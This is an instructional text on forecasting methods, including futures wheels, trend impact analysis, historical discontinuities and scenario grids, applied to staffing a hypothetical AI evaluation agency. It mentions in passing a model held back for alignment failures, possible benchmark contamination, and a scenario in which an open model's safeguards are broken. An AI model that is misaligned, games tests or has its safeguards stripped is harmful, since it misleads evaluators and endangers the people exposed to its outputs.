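| A trial in 2027 lets 40 evaluators handle at least nine systems a year | Will software do more than half of the work of an average examination in 2030? | Time sheets, with a fixed list of what counts as work |

Each panellist works alone for a week, reads the others' reasons, attends one meeting and then revises in private. On the submissions question, the first-round median is 65 per cent with compulsory examination and 20 per cent without it. The discussion raises a possibility that few had considered, which is that developers might respond to a compulsory scheme by releasing fewer, larger models and updating each one many times without a new submission. The second-round median for the compulsory case falls to 55 per cent, with the middle half of the answers between 35 and 75 per cent.

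The agency uses the median for its main plan because two of the developers' employees would benefit if the agency expected little work. It also checks the mean for signs that the median ignores a minority, and finds none, since the mean is 54 per cent. A 55 per cent chance is too low to start building, but a 20 per cent chance if examination stays voluntary is too high to forget about the site. The agency therefore takes an option to buy the land, which costs a fraction of the land's price and lasts until after the vote. It also asks its lawyers to draft a rule on when an updated model counts as a new one, because the panel's argument showed that the number of submissions depends on this.

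## Working out what a trend implies

The agency now has a projected task horizon for the end of 2027 and a panel's probabilities for 2028 to 2030, but the finance ministry can't work out from either how many evaluators to pay for. A longer task horizon leads to a larger staff only through several steps, each of which takes time and may not happen. Planners use a futures wheel to find these steps, and trend impact analysis to calculate how unprecedented events would change a projected path.

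### Drawing a futures wheel

*The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes a structured brainstorming method that Glenn invented in 1971. A group leader writes a trend in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what follows from it. The answers go at the ends of short spokes, forming a ring around the trend. The leader then asks the group to forget the trend and name the most likely effects of each answer, which form a second ring. This makes people justify each effect by the one just before it. For example, a group can easily write "unemployment rises" next to "AI improves", but would find it harder to justify as an effect of "firms automate their software testing".

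*Explore the futures* (Muench, Asikainen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop guide for the European Commission, recommends groups of four to seven people. Groups usually stop by the third ring, before everyone tires, and must cover social, technological, economic, environmental and political effects. Glenn had added a similar list to his method because people tend to stay within their field. Economists, for example, mostly think of economic effects.

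Practitioners differ on how strictly a group should filter the effects it proposes. Under Peter Wagschal's "rule of unanimity", which Glenn describes, an effect goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible, because the exercise otherwise quickly becomes speculation. Muench and colleagues collect ideas without seeking consensus and accept effects that contradict each other. In their example, closer scrutiny of governments could raise public trust through greater openness, or lower it by uncovering scandals. Wagschal's rule has a drawback for an agency that worries about surprises, since one sceptic can remove the only unusual idea. The agency could collect ideas freely and require unanimity only for the effects it will spend money on.

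Glenn concedes that a group using a futures wheel can mistake correlation for cause, and that the wheel doesn't show clearly when each effect would occur or how likely it is. Muench and colleagues give each ring a time frame, such as five years, but effects in the same ring can take very different amounts of time. A planner can make the wheel more useful by noting on each link how long the effect would take and what condition it depends on.

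### The agency's wheel

The agency writes "AI completes week-long software tasks" in the centre, meaning that a system has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. It reaches 40 hours in September 2026 if it doubles every four months, and in February 2027 if it doubles every seven. The delays, conditions and effects below are illustrative.

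| Effect | Follows from | Delay | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations need week-long test tasks | The trend | None | The agency still tests systems at the limit of their ability |
| Developers build new models faster | The trend | 6–12 months | Checking a system's work takes less time than doing it |
| Other firms hand whole projects to AI | The trend | 1–4 years | Systems are dependable, and someone accepts liability for mistakes |
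| The agency automates part of its work | The trend | 6–12 months | Evaluators can tell good automated work from bad |
| An examination takes a quarter more staff time | Week-long test tasks | 3 months | People still read the records of long runs |
| Submissions rise from six to eight a year | Faster development | 6 months | Developers submit new models instead of updating old ones |
| The agency re-examines systems already in use | Projects handed to AI | 1 year | The law gives it access |
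| An examination takes a third less staff time | Automated work | 6 months | The trial in 2027 succeeds |

Forty evaluators now examine six systems a year, so an examination takes 6.7 person-years. A quarter more makes 8.3, and automation that saves a third of that would bring it down to 5.6. The number of evaluators the agency needs depends on which links hold:

| | Six submissions | Eight submissions |
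|---|---|---|
| No automation | 50 | 67 |
| Automation saves a third | 34 | 45 |

Two effects on the wheel contradict each other, because longer tasks lengthen an examination while automation shortens it. Glenn regards contradictions as useful when they expose a choice managers have to make. Here the choice is how much to invest in the automation trial. If the trial succeeds, the agency would need 16 fewer evaluators with six submissions and 22 fewer with eight. A wheel for the US National Security Agency also contained a contradiction, linking the NSA's growing dependence on software to both "more control" and "less control".

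Adding up the delays along a chain gives a date. The extra submissions should come 12 to 18 months after systems reach week-long tasks, so between September 2027 and August 2028. The agency would have to recruit staff for them in 2027, before they appear in its register.

The test budget follows from another chain of consequences. Timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks takes 2,400 hours, or 1.2 person-years, and 100-hour tasks would take 3 person-years. The agency will have to repeat this work because of a feedback loop. A developer learns something about the agency's tasks from each examination, which may help its next system do better on them, and the agency then has to write new ones. Glenn's example of such a loop is highways, which attract drivers and become congested, leading to more highways.

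### From capability to adoption to effect

The weakest chain on this futures wheel runs from the trend through other firms to systems in use. Its delay is long partly because firms need systems that succeed more than half the time. If the 80 per cent horizon stays at a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, systems will reach 80 per cent reliability on week-long tasks between October 2027 and January 2029. Waiting for that reliability adds 13 to 23 months, not counting the time firms need to negotiate contracts and reorganise departments.

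Evidence from 2026 suggests that reorganisation is only part of the lag. OpenAI's researchers have early access to the company's models and good reason to use them, yet the company estimates that its agents still need help with most research tasks that take several hours. Where people have already adopted the technology, the remaining gap must come from the work itself, which is messier than a test. The gap Naam calculated between test results and real research at Google and OpenAI is about five doublings. Closing it would take roughly 20 months to three years even if ability on real work grows as fast as ability on tests, which Naam doubts.

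Adoption may also fail to produce useful output. The agency's own automation link depends on AI doing work like designing evaluations, and AI systems failed at that work in METR's trial. The saving of a third is therefore among the least certain figures on the wheel.

The lag may be much shorter inside the companies that build AI. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, new models could start reaching the agency faster well before most firms have changed how they work. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore a reason to postpone plans to re-examine systems in use, but a poor reason to postpone hiring.

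A futures wheel makes distant effects look as certain as near ones. In *The Futures Polygon Development*, Pacinelli (2018) adds estimates of likelihood to Glenn's method, which he considers indispensable, and asks how long each effect takes to peak and how long it lasts. If there is a 50 per cent chance that other firms will hand whole projects to AI by 2029, and a 60 per cent chance that the agency will have to re-examine systems if they do, the chance of re-examination by this route is 30 per cent. Somebody has to judge these conditional probabilities, and Pacinelli names this subjectivity as the main problem with his approach.

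### Trend impact analysis

Pacinelli took his questions about timing from the work of Theodore Gordon, whom The Millennium Project (2024) credits with trend impact analysis among many other methods. The method addresses a problem with plain extrapolation, which assumes that the forces of the past will continue. Mills and Bishop (2000), in *Applied Futurism*, a study text for actuaries, set out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

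1. Extend the trend to get the baseline.
2. List events that would push the quantity off that path. Each must be plausible, large enough to matter and possible to verify afterwards. A panel of experts usually chooses them.
3. For each event, estimate the probability that it will have happened by several dates. Estimate also how long its effect takes to begin, to peak and to settle, and how large it is at the peak and after settling.
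4. Multiply each effect by its probability and add the results to the baseline, allowing for the delays. This gives the adjusted path.
5. Calculate the spread around that path. With many events, a computer decides at random whether and when each one happens, adds up the effects, and repeats this thousands of times.

The delays matter because an effect can change direction. In an example from Mills and Bishop, an event has a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2010 and a 50 per cent chance by 2020. It raises the quantity by 15 per cent after five years but lowers it by 5 per cent after ten. The effect in 2020 is therefore −5 per cent if the event happens by 2010, and +15 per cent if it happens later, say in 2015. Each case has a 25 per cent chance, so the expected effect in 2020 is 0.25 × (−5) + 0.25 × 15 = +2.5 per cent. A serious AI accident might similarly raise and then lower the number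 of systems submitted to the agency, if worried developers first rushed to submit theirs and some later left the market.

### When the average equals the baseline

The agency sets its baseline workload for 2030 at 100 and considers two events, with illustrative figures. Developers might merge because training costs outrun their revenue, which has a probability of 0.3 and would lower the workload by 40. Parliament might require a full examination of every major update, which has a probability of 0.2 and would raise it by 60. If the events are independent and their effects add up, there are four possible outcomes:

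| What happens | Probability | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 100 |
| Merger only | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 60 |
| Update rule only | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 160 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 120 |

The expected workload is 100 − 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 100, the same as the baseline. An official who saw only this figure would miss the effect of the two events. There is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them happens, and the workload could be as low as 60 or as high as 160. An agency staffed for 100 would have too many people in 24 per cent of cases and too few in 20 per cent.

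Some measures of spread hide this too. Mills and Bishop note that analysts commonly report the upper and lower quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the outcomes. Here both quartiles are 100, because the low outcome has a probability just under a quarter and the two high ones together have 20 per cent. The standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the mean, is 30, so it does show the spread. With so few outcomes, though, the full table is more useful than any summary.

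The same happens along the whole path. Suppose the merger has a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by the end of 2029. The update rule has chances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent by the same dates, and each event takes full effect a year after it happens. The baseline is 100 in every year.

| Year | Expected workload | Chance that at least one event has taken effect | Standard deviation |
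|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 99 | 14.5% | 18 |
| 2029 | 98 | 28% | 24 |
| 2030 | 100 | 44% | 30 |

The expected workload stays almost flat, but the uncertainty around it grows by two-thirds in two years. The trend itself may also be wrong, which adds to that uncertainty. If the baseline for 2030 has an independent standard deviation of 30, the total standard deviation is about 42.

### Objections and repairs

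The probabilities are invented, or at best a panel's judgement about events that have never happened. Lowering or raising each by half gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45 for the merger and 0.1 to 0.3 for the update rule. The expected workload then ranges from 88 to 112, and the chance of at least one event from about 24 to 62 per cent. An agency with such weak estimates should not draw conclusions from a small shift in the mean. The outcomes of 60 and 160 depend only on the sizes of the effects, which the agency can estimate better because it knows how long its own examinations take.

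The assumption that the events are independent is also doubtful. A merger might persuade parliament to watch the remaining developers more closely, or it might make an update rule seem unnecessary. The table below holds each event's overall probability fixed and varies only the relation between the events.

| Relation between the events | Chance of at least one | Expected workload | Standard deviation | Highest workload |
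|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 50% | 100 | 35 | 160 |
| They are independent | 44% | 100 | 30 | 160 |
| Parliament acts only after a merger | 30% | 100 | 15 | 120 |

The expected workload stays at 100 in every case, so the agency cannot use it to detect that it has misjudged the relation. The spread changes a great deal, and in the last case the outcome that would strain the agency most disappears. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a technique that Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966 to estimate how future events affect one another's chances. Analysts can combine it with trend impact analysis. The technique requires more judgements, since ten events form 45 pairs.

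Gordon's original method also gives each event a single size of effect. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* (Agami, Omran and colleagues, 2008) adds degrees of severity. If the update rule comes, it might have a 50 per cent chance of covering only updates with new abilities and adding 20 to the workload, a 30 per cent chance of adding 60, and a 20 per cent chance of covering every update and adding 160. The average effect is still 60, so the expected workload remains 100, but there is now a 4 per cent chance that the workload more than doubles, which the simpler version ruled out. Adding severity improves the method when the form an event will take is as uncertain as whether it will happen, although the extra figures are as much a matter of judgement as the original ones.

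None of these refinements helps with events that nobody listed, and Mills and Bishop say the list is certainly incomplete. An omitted event could move the expected workload in either direction. If it is independent of the others, though, it can only widen the spread, so the calculated range will usually be too narrow. An analyst can add an entry for "something else" and base its rough probability on how often large jumps have happened in other technologies, but the size and direction of its effect remain guesses.

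Mills and Bishop list the Federal Aviation Administration and a commercial forecaster of drug markets among the method's users. This shows that organisations have found the method practical, but not that its forecasts are more accurate than plain extrapolation. A stronger reason to use it is that planners have to write down what could change a trend and by how much, so others can challenge each figure.

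The agency estimates that its baseline workload for 2030 would need 50 evaluators. It therefore tells the finance ministry that it may need 30 evaluators (24 per cent probability), 50 (56 per cent), 60 (6 per cent) or 80 (14 per cent). It leaves the average out of the summary and asks the panel to spend its next meeting looking for missing events before anyone refines the probabilities of the two already listed.

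## Allowing for sudden jumps and stalls

To put a probability on the "something else" entry in its trend impact analysis, the agency has to consider how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and whether AI is likely to. Progress could also stall, in which case the agency would have hired specialists to test systems that never arrive.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a change much larger than the earlier trend would suggest for that period. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

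*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps in 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, meaning at least a hundred years of progress. Fourteen of the large jumps were also robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a plain departure from it. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and the most extreme was the atomic bomb. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

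The two AI trends in the study were much smoother. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that the most noticeable deviation from the trend was four years.

### Why the count is not a base rate

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but this doesn't mean AI has a one-in-three chance of one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching for images of graphs with sudden bends. They then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and regard their figures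 as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Even with an unbiased sample, the panel's probability would depend on whether it counted jumps per year or per data point. The study found 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which gives about a 1 per cent chance of a jump over the nine years to 2035. It also found that 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps, which gives about a 35 per cent chance of at least one jump if an AI series gains 30 new data points by 2035. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI. The yearly figure is low partly because some trends include thousands of years with few records.

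The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that continued this acceleration.

Years of progress are also a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. If task horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump would be thirty doublings at once, or a billionfold increase. AI could upset every plan the agency has without a jump large enough for AI Impacts to count. The agency therefore sets its own threshold at a year's expected progress arriving at once. That is an eightfold increase if the doubling time is four months, and about threefold if it is seven.

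The study is more useful for explaining how jumps happen. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but for years none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for crossing the ocean rose about fourfold. Anyone who had followed both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted this. AI agents could cross a similar threshold. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step project right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes about 8 per cent of such projects without error. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 61 per cent. A forecaster who measured only finished projects would see a jump, although the reliability of each step had risen by only four percentage points.

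Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume the old rate will resume from the new level.

### A jump on one test

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test in which systems explore unfamiliar environments, is a recent example. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every environment. The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the same standard harness.

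The scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and takes one action at a time. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the score for each level falls with the square of the extra actions a system takes compared with people, and later levels count for more. A system that completes every level but needs a fixed multiple of the human number of actions would therefore score as follows:

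| Actions compared with people | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1% |
| 5 times | 4% |
| 2.5 times | 16% |
| 1.25 times | 64% |

Each row halves the number of actions, yet most of the rise in the score comes in the last step. This probably explains only part of Astra's result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, frontier systems tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, but with the provider's adapter Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

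The harness can also raise a score without any change in the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record as it grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that after Astra's launch many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 when both models use the standard harness.

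A gain of 55 points is still large, but there is hardly any trend to compare it with. OpenAI's successive models GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 0.4, 7.8 and 62.7 per cent. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives about 15 per cent for the third, far below Astra's result. Assuming a constant growth factor instead gives an impossible 152 per cent, so Astra fell short of that trend.

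Training on similar puzzles might also raise a score. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize reports nothing similar for Astra, and it bases official scores on games it has not published.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but broader evidence suggests a smaller change. Epoch's index of many tests stayed close to the fast path for task horizons, even with Astra included. A general leap in ability should have raised it further above that path. The agency can reasonably conclude that AI became much better at learning unfamiliar environments within six months, and that the agency's other trend lines still hold. If its tests involve unfamiliar software or networks, though, it should expect them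 to become easy for AI sooner than the trend suggests.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The main reason to expect a larger break is a feedback loop:

1. AI systems take over part of AI research, such as writing the code for experiments.
2. Researchers complete more experiments in the same time and find improvements sooner.
3. Developers build these improvements into the next system, which can take over more of the research.
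4. The easiest improvements run out, so each further one takes more research to find.

Progress accelerates if the third step outweighs the fourth. A simple model expresses this with one number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research it does grows in proportion to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next three take:

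| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 2.6 years |

If r is above 1, the loop accelerates until something outside the model stops it, such as a shortage of chips. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. Researchers estimate r from past progress, when people did the research, and if the estimate is close to 1, a small error can reverse the conclusion.

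Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) builds a loop of this kind into a larger model. The model combines hardware, software and spending into "effective compute", and AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute rises. Besides the returns to research, two parameters largely determine the speed of takeoff. One is how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The other is how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the work as a whole. For example, if AI makes half of the research work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole goes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as fast.

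The AI Futures Project's model starts with an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's task horizons to estimate the effective compute such a system would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster software engineers work with AI, subtract 1, and extrapolate the result. For example, if engineers worked three times as fast with AI as without it, the result would be 2. If that doubled every six months, they would work 33 times as fast after two years, but if it doubled every year, they would work 9 times as fast. The new method therefore depends on an uncertain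 doubling time, as the old one did.

Once coding is automated, the pace of progress in the model depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at choosing which experiments to run. In METR's November tests, AI systems were weaker at judgement than at coding, which suggests that this stage will be harder to automate.

The project's dates have moved a long way within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date changed partly because he reduced the horizon he required, at 80 per cent success, from three years of work to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The team's November forecast of 2027 is for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated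 coder, so the forecasts moved further than the dates alone suggest.

### Evidence on how strong the loop is

The November forecast is based mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. Lifland and colleagues report that the researchers estimated progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, AI would then account for a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's own story of very rapid progress.

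Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising too. Zvi, a commentator who expects rapid progress, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company first put it at 1.5 times or more, then at about 1.7, and at about 1.9 when it included its latest unreleased models. Zvi concedes that the released models alone could also suggest that one model made a leap and the pace otherwise stayed the same. An agency that sees only released systems would therefore notice an acceleration late.

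Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the evidence it redacted was commercially sensitive, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The estimate also rests on scores in well-specified tests, and AI might be speeding up exactly the kinds of work that such tests measure.

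Naam's objection that tests leave out the complications of real work also applies here. But he could not find data from Anthropic as good as the data from OpenAI and Google, so he and METR disagree partly because they studied different companies with different measures. Research at Anthropic could have accelerated while OpenAI's agents remained unreliable on longer tasks.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is also a long way from full automation. If the stages of research run in sequence and nothing else changes, it means AI has removed about 41 per cent of the time they take. A tenfold speed-up would require removing 90 per cent. The work still to be automated includes tasks at which OpenAI's agents often fail, such as launching training runs. Research has probably begun to accelerate at one or more leading developers, but the evidence does not show that the acceleration will keep reinforcing itself.

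Earlier predictions of a jump are a reason for caution. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that task horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 because developers were using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump. Greenblatt later erred in the other direction. According to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

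### How progress could stall

The trend in computing power showed that electricity and chips could limit the growth of training runs by the early 2030s. A shortage of training material could limit progress sooner in some fields. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if their training covered it well enough and something can check their answers exactly. Developers have to pay to assemble that knowledge and build the checks, so they start where the returns are highest. Programs can test code automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether advice on a merger was right. This kind of limit would slow some abilities while others kept improving. In spring 2026 the foundation wrote that the latest models had limited ability to handle new domains, but by September Astra had beaten people's efficiency on the foundation's test of unfamiliar environments.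 The agency should therefore treat claims about such limits with as much caution as claims about jumps.

A financial correction could slow the whole field at once. Most of the money for the largest training runs depends on investors who expect a return. If investors lost confidence, companies would still own the chips they had bought, so existing systems would probably stay in use and become cheaper. Developers would release new frontier systems less often, and some might merge.

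Developers or governments could also halt progress deliberately after an accident. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. By early December, however, *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Competition and revenue probably favour short pauses like this one unless a government or an agreement among companies imposes a longer one. A company may also continue its research while holding back a release, which could make the next system a larger jump.

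A pause and a lasting slowdown can look identical at first. The table starts from the 12-hour task horizon of February 2026, with a doubling time of four months. In the second row, all progress stops for six months during 2027. In the third, the doubling time rises to eight months at the end of 2026 and stays there.

| Path | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 543 hours | 278,000 hours |
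| Six-month pause | 192 hours | 98,000 hours |
| Lasting slowdown | 192 hours | 4,300 hours |

At the end of 2027, the agency could not tell from the task horizon alone which of these two breaks had happened. Because the results differ by a factor of more than twenty three years later, it would need to know the cause. After a pause, it should keep its plans and delay them by six months, but a shortage of chips or money would justify building less.

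Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread slowly even without such a limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Companies first have to turn a new method into useful products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. In hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to wait for evidence that a system is safe.

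Software is an exception so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. This shows that firms buy quickly, though a rise in what they produce would be stronger evidence. Fast adoption in software matters for the feedback loop, because AI companies can use AI in their own research long before hospitals adopt it. But if systems can learn some skills only through use in the real world, slow adoption would also hold back their abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest as a forecast of deployment and of changes in society. It gives the agency a reason to expect the number of deployed systems it has to re-examine to rise gradually, but is less useful for predicting how capable the next submission will be.

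### Planning for a jump and a stall in every band

Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes nothing decisive can happen in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when events take longer. The agency therefore includes one illustrative jump and one illustrative stall in every time band.

| Band | Jump | Stall | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | The pace of progress doubles from January | All progress stops for six months after an accident | Outside experts on call, and hiring contracts with staggered start dates |
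| 2028–2030 | One developer's systems replace its researchers | Investors withdraw and several developers merge | Legal access to systems that companies use only internally, and evaluators who can also examine deployed systems |
| 2031–2035 | Systems outgrow every test that people can mark | Power and chips cap the size of training runs | A site with room to grow that the agency can also lease out |

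It then widens its forecast range for the 50 per cent task horizon at the end of 2027, which was about 100 to 550 hours. A six-month pause on the slow path would reduce the lower end to about 60 hours. If the doubling time on the fast path fell from four months to two at the start of 2027, the upper end would rise to about 4,300 hours, or two years of one person's work.

A single range from 60 to 4,300 hours would be too wide to budget with. The agency therefore reports the original range as its main forecast and lists the two breaks separately, each with a provisional probability of 10 per cent. It bases these probabilities on the panel's judgement because it cannot derive them from the historical study. Stating the reasons also makes the range easier to correct. If no pause has begun by July 2027, a six-month pause can no longer fit into the year, and the agency can start to raise the bottom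 figure.

To detect a jump early, the agency needs information from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains to be how much AI speeds up AI research, and they warn that outsiders' estimates of this would be far less reliable than the companies' own. Companies may hesitate to share such figures with competitors or regulators. The agency asks each developer to report confidentially, every three months, how long a fixed set of research jobs takes with and without AI, and how capable its best unreleased system is.

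## Building a set of scenarios

The agency cannot give a useful range for its workload from 2031 onward, so it has to describe several different worlds it might be working in. Planners usually build such scenarios systematically, because a set that staff invented would probably reflect whatever they had been reading. They first find the critical uncertainties, the factors that are both highly uncertain and very important to the outcome. Next they define how each could turn out, combine these possibilities and remove combinations that contradict themselves. They then choose a few contrasting cases, write them up and send them to reviewers. The main methods differ in how they combine the possibilities, which affects the futures that end up in the set.

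### Finding and defining the uncertainties

The agency first sets aside what is already settled, as Shell's planners did. The pool of qualified recruits, for example, should be about the same in every scenario.

That still leaves a long list. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that published five scenarios for advanced AI in 2025, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine. It kept factors that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions, and that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped "upstream" factors, such as a global economic crisis, which would matter mainly by making it harder for developers to raise money. It also dropped "downstream" ones, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The agency drops the number of systems submitted because it is downstream of how many developers there are and what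 the law requires. It keeps those two factors and the speed of progress.

Each uncertainty then needs clearly defined outcomes. The Government Office for Science rates each of its uncertainties on a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what is plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than today's. The Centre uses yes-or-no definitions with thresholds. Its "automated AI R&D", for instance, requires AI agents that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A threshold is easier to check later, but it puts a 2.9-fold speed-up in the same category as no speed-up. The agency chooses three illustrative states for each uncertainty.

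| Uncertainty, 2031–2035 | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Slow: the best systems complete up to half a year of one person's work | Steady: they complete projects that take a team several years | Fast: they do nearly all AI research |
| Frontier developers | Three | Eight | Twenty or more |
| Examination | Voluntary | Compulsory before release | Compulsory for internal systems too |

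### Two axes

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is a two-by-two grid. Planners pick the two most important uncertainties, give each two outcomes and write a scenario for each corner. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), from the World Economic Forum, builds its grid from AI advancement and the development of workers' skills. In the corner where both go well, "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential breakthroughs and most people are ready to use it.

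A two-axis grid is easy to remember, but it leaves out everything except its two variables. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, places five scenarios according to whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes these dimensions in the accompanying text as "not precisely defined" and each scenario's place on them as approximate. Each scenario has two endings. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress is gradual and many developers compete. One ending has cheap, useful AI and well-defended companies. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a powerful open model, and hackers use uncensored versions of it to overwhelm small firms and local governments. Both endings belong in roughly the same part of the grid, although an agency that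 tests safeguards would have far more to do in the second.

The Centre built its scenarios from the nine factors and used this two-axis grid only to help readers navigate them. This is a better use of a grid than building scenarios from it, unless two uncertainties dominate the decision.

### Levels of one variable

Another approach is to describe several levels of a single uncertainty. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four paths for AI capability. It rates each path on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and illustrates it with the length of task that AI systems would complete in half of their attempts.

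| Path | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It levels off at double its present value | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling at the present rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time | More than a month |

The days in the table seem to be 24 hours long. If task length was two hours in autumn 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would reach about 560 hours by mid-2030. That is about 24 such days, or more than three months of one person's work.

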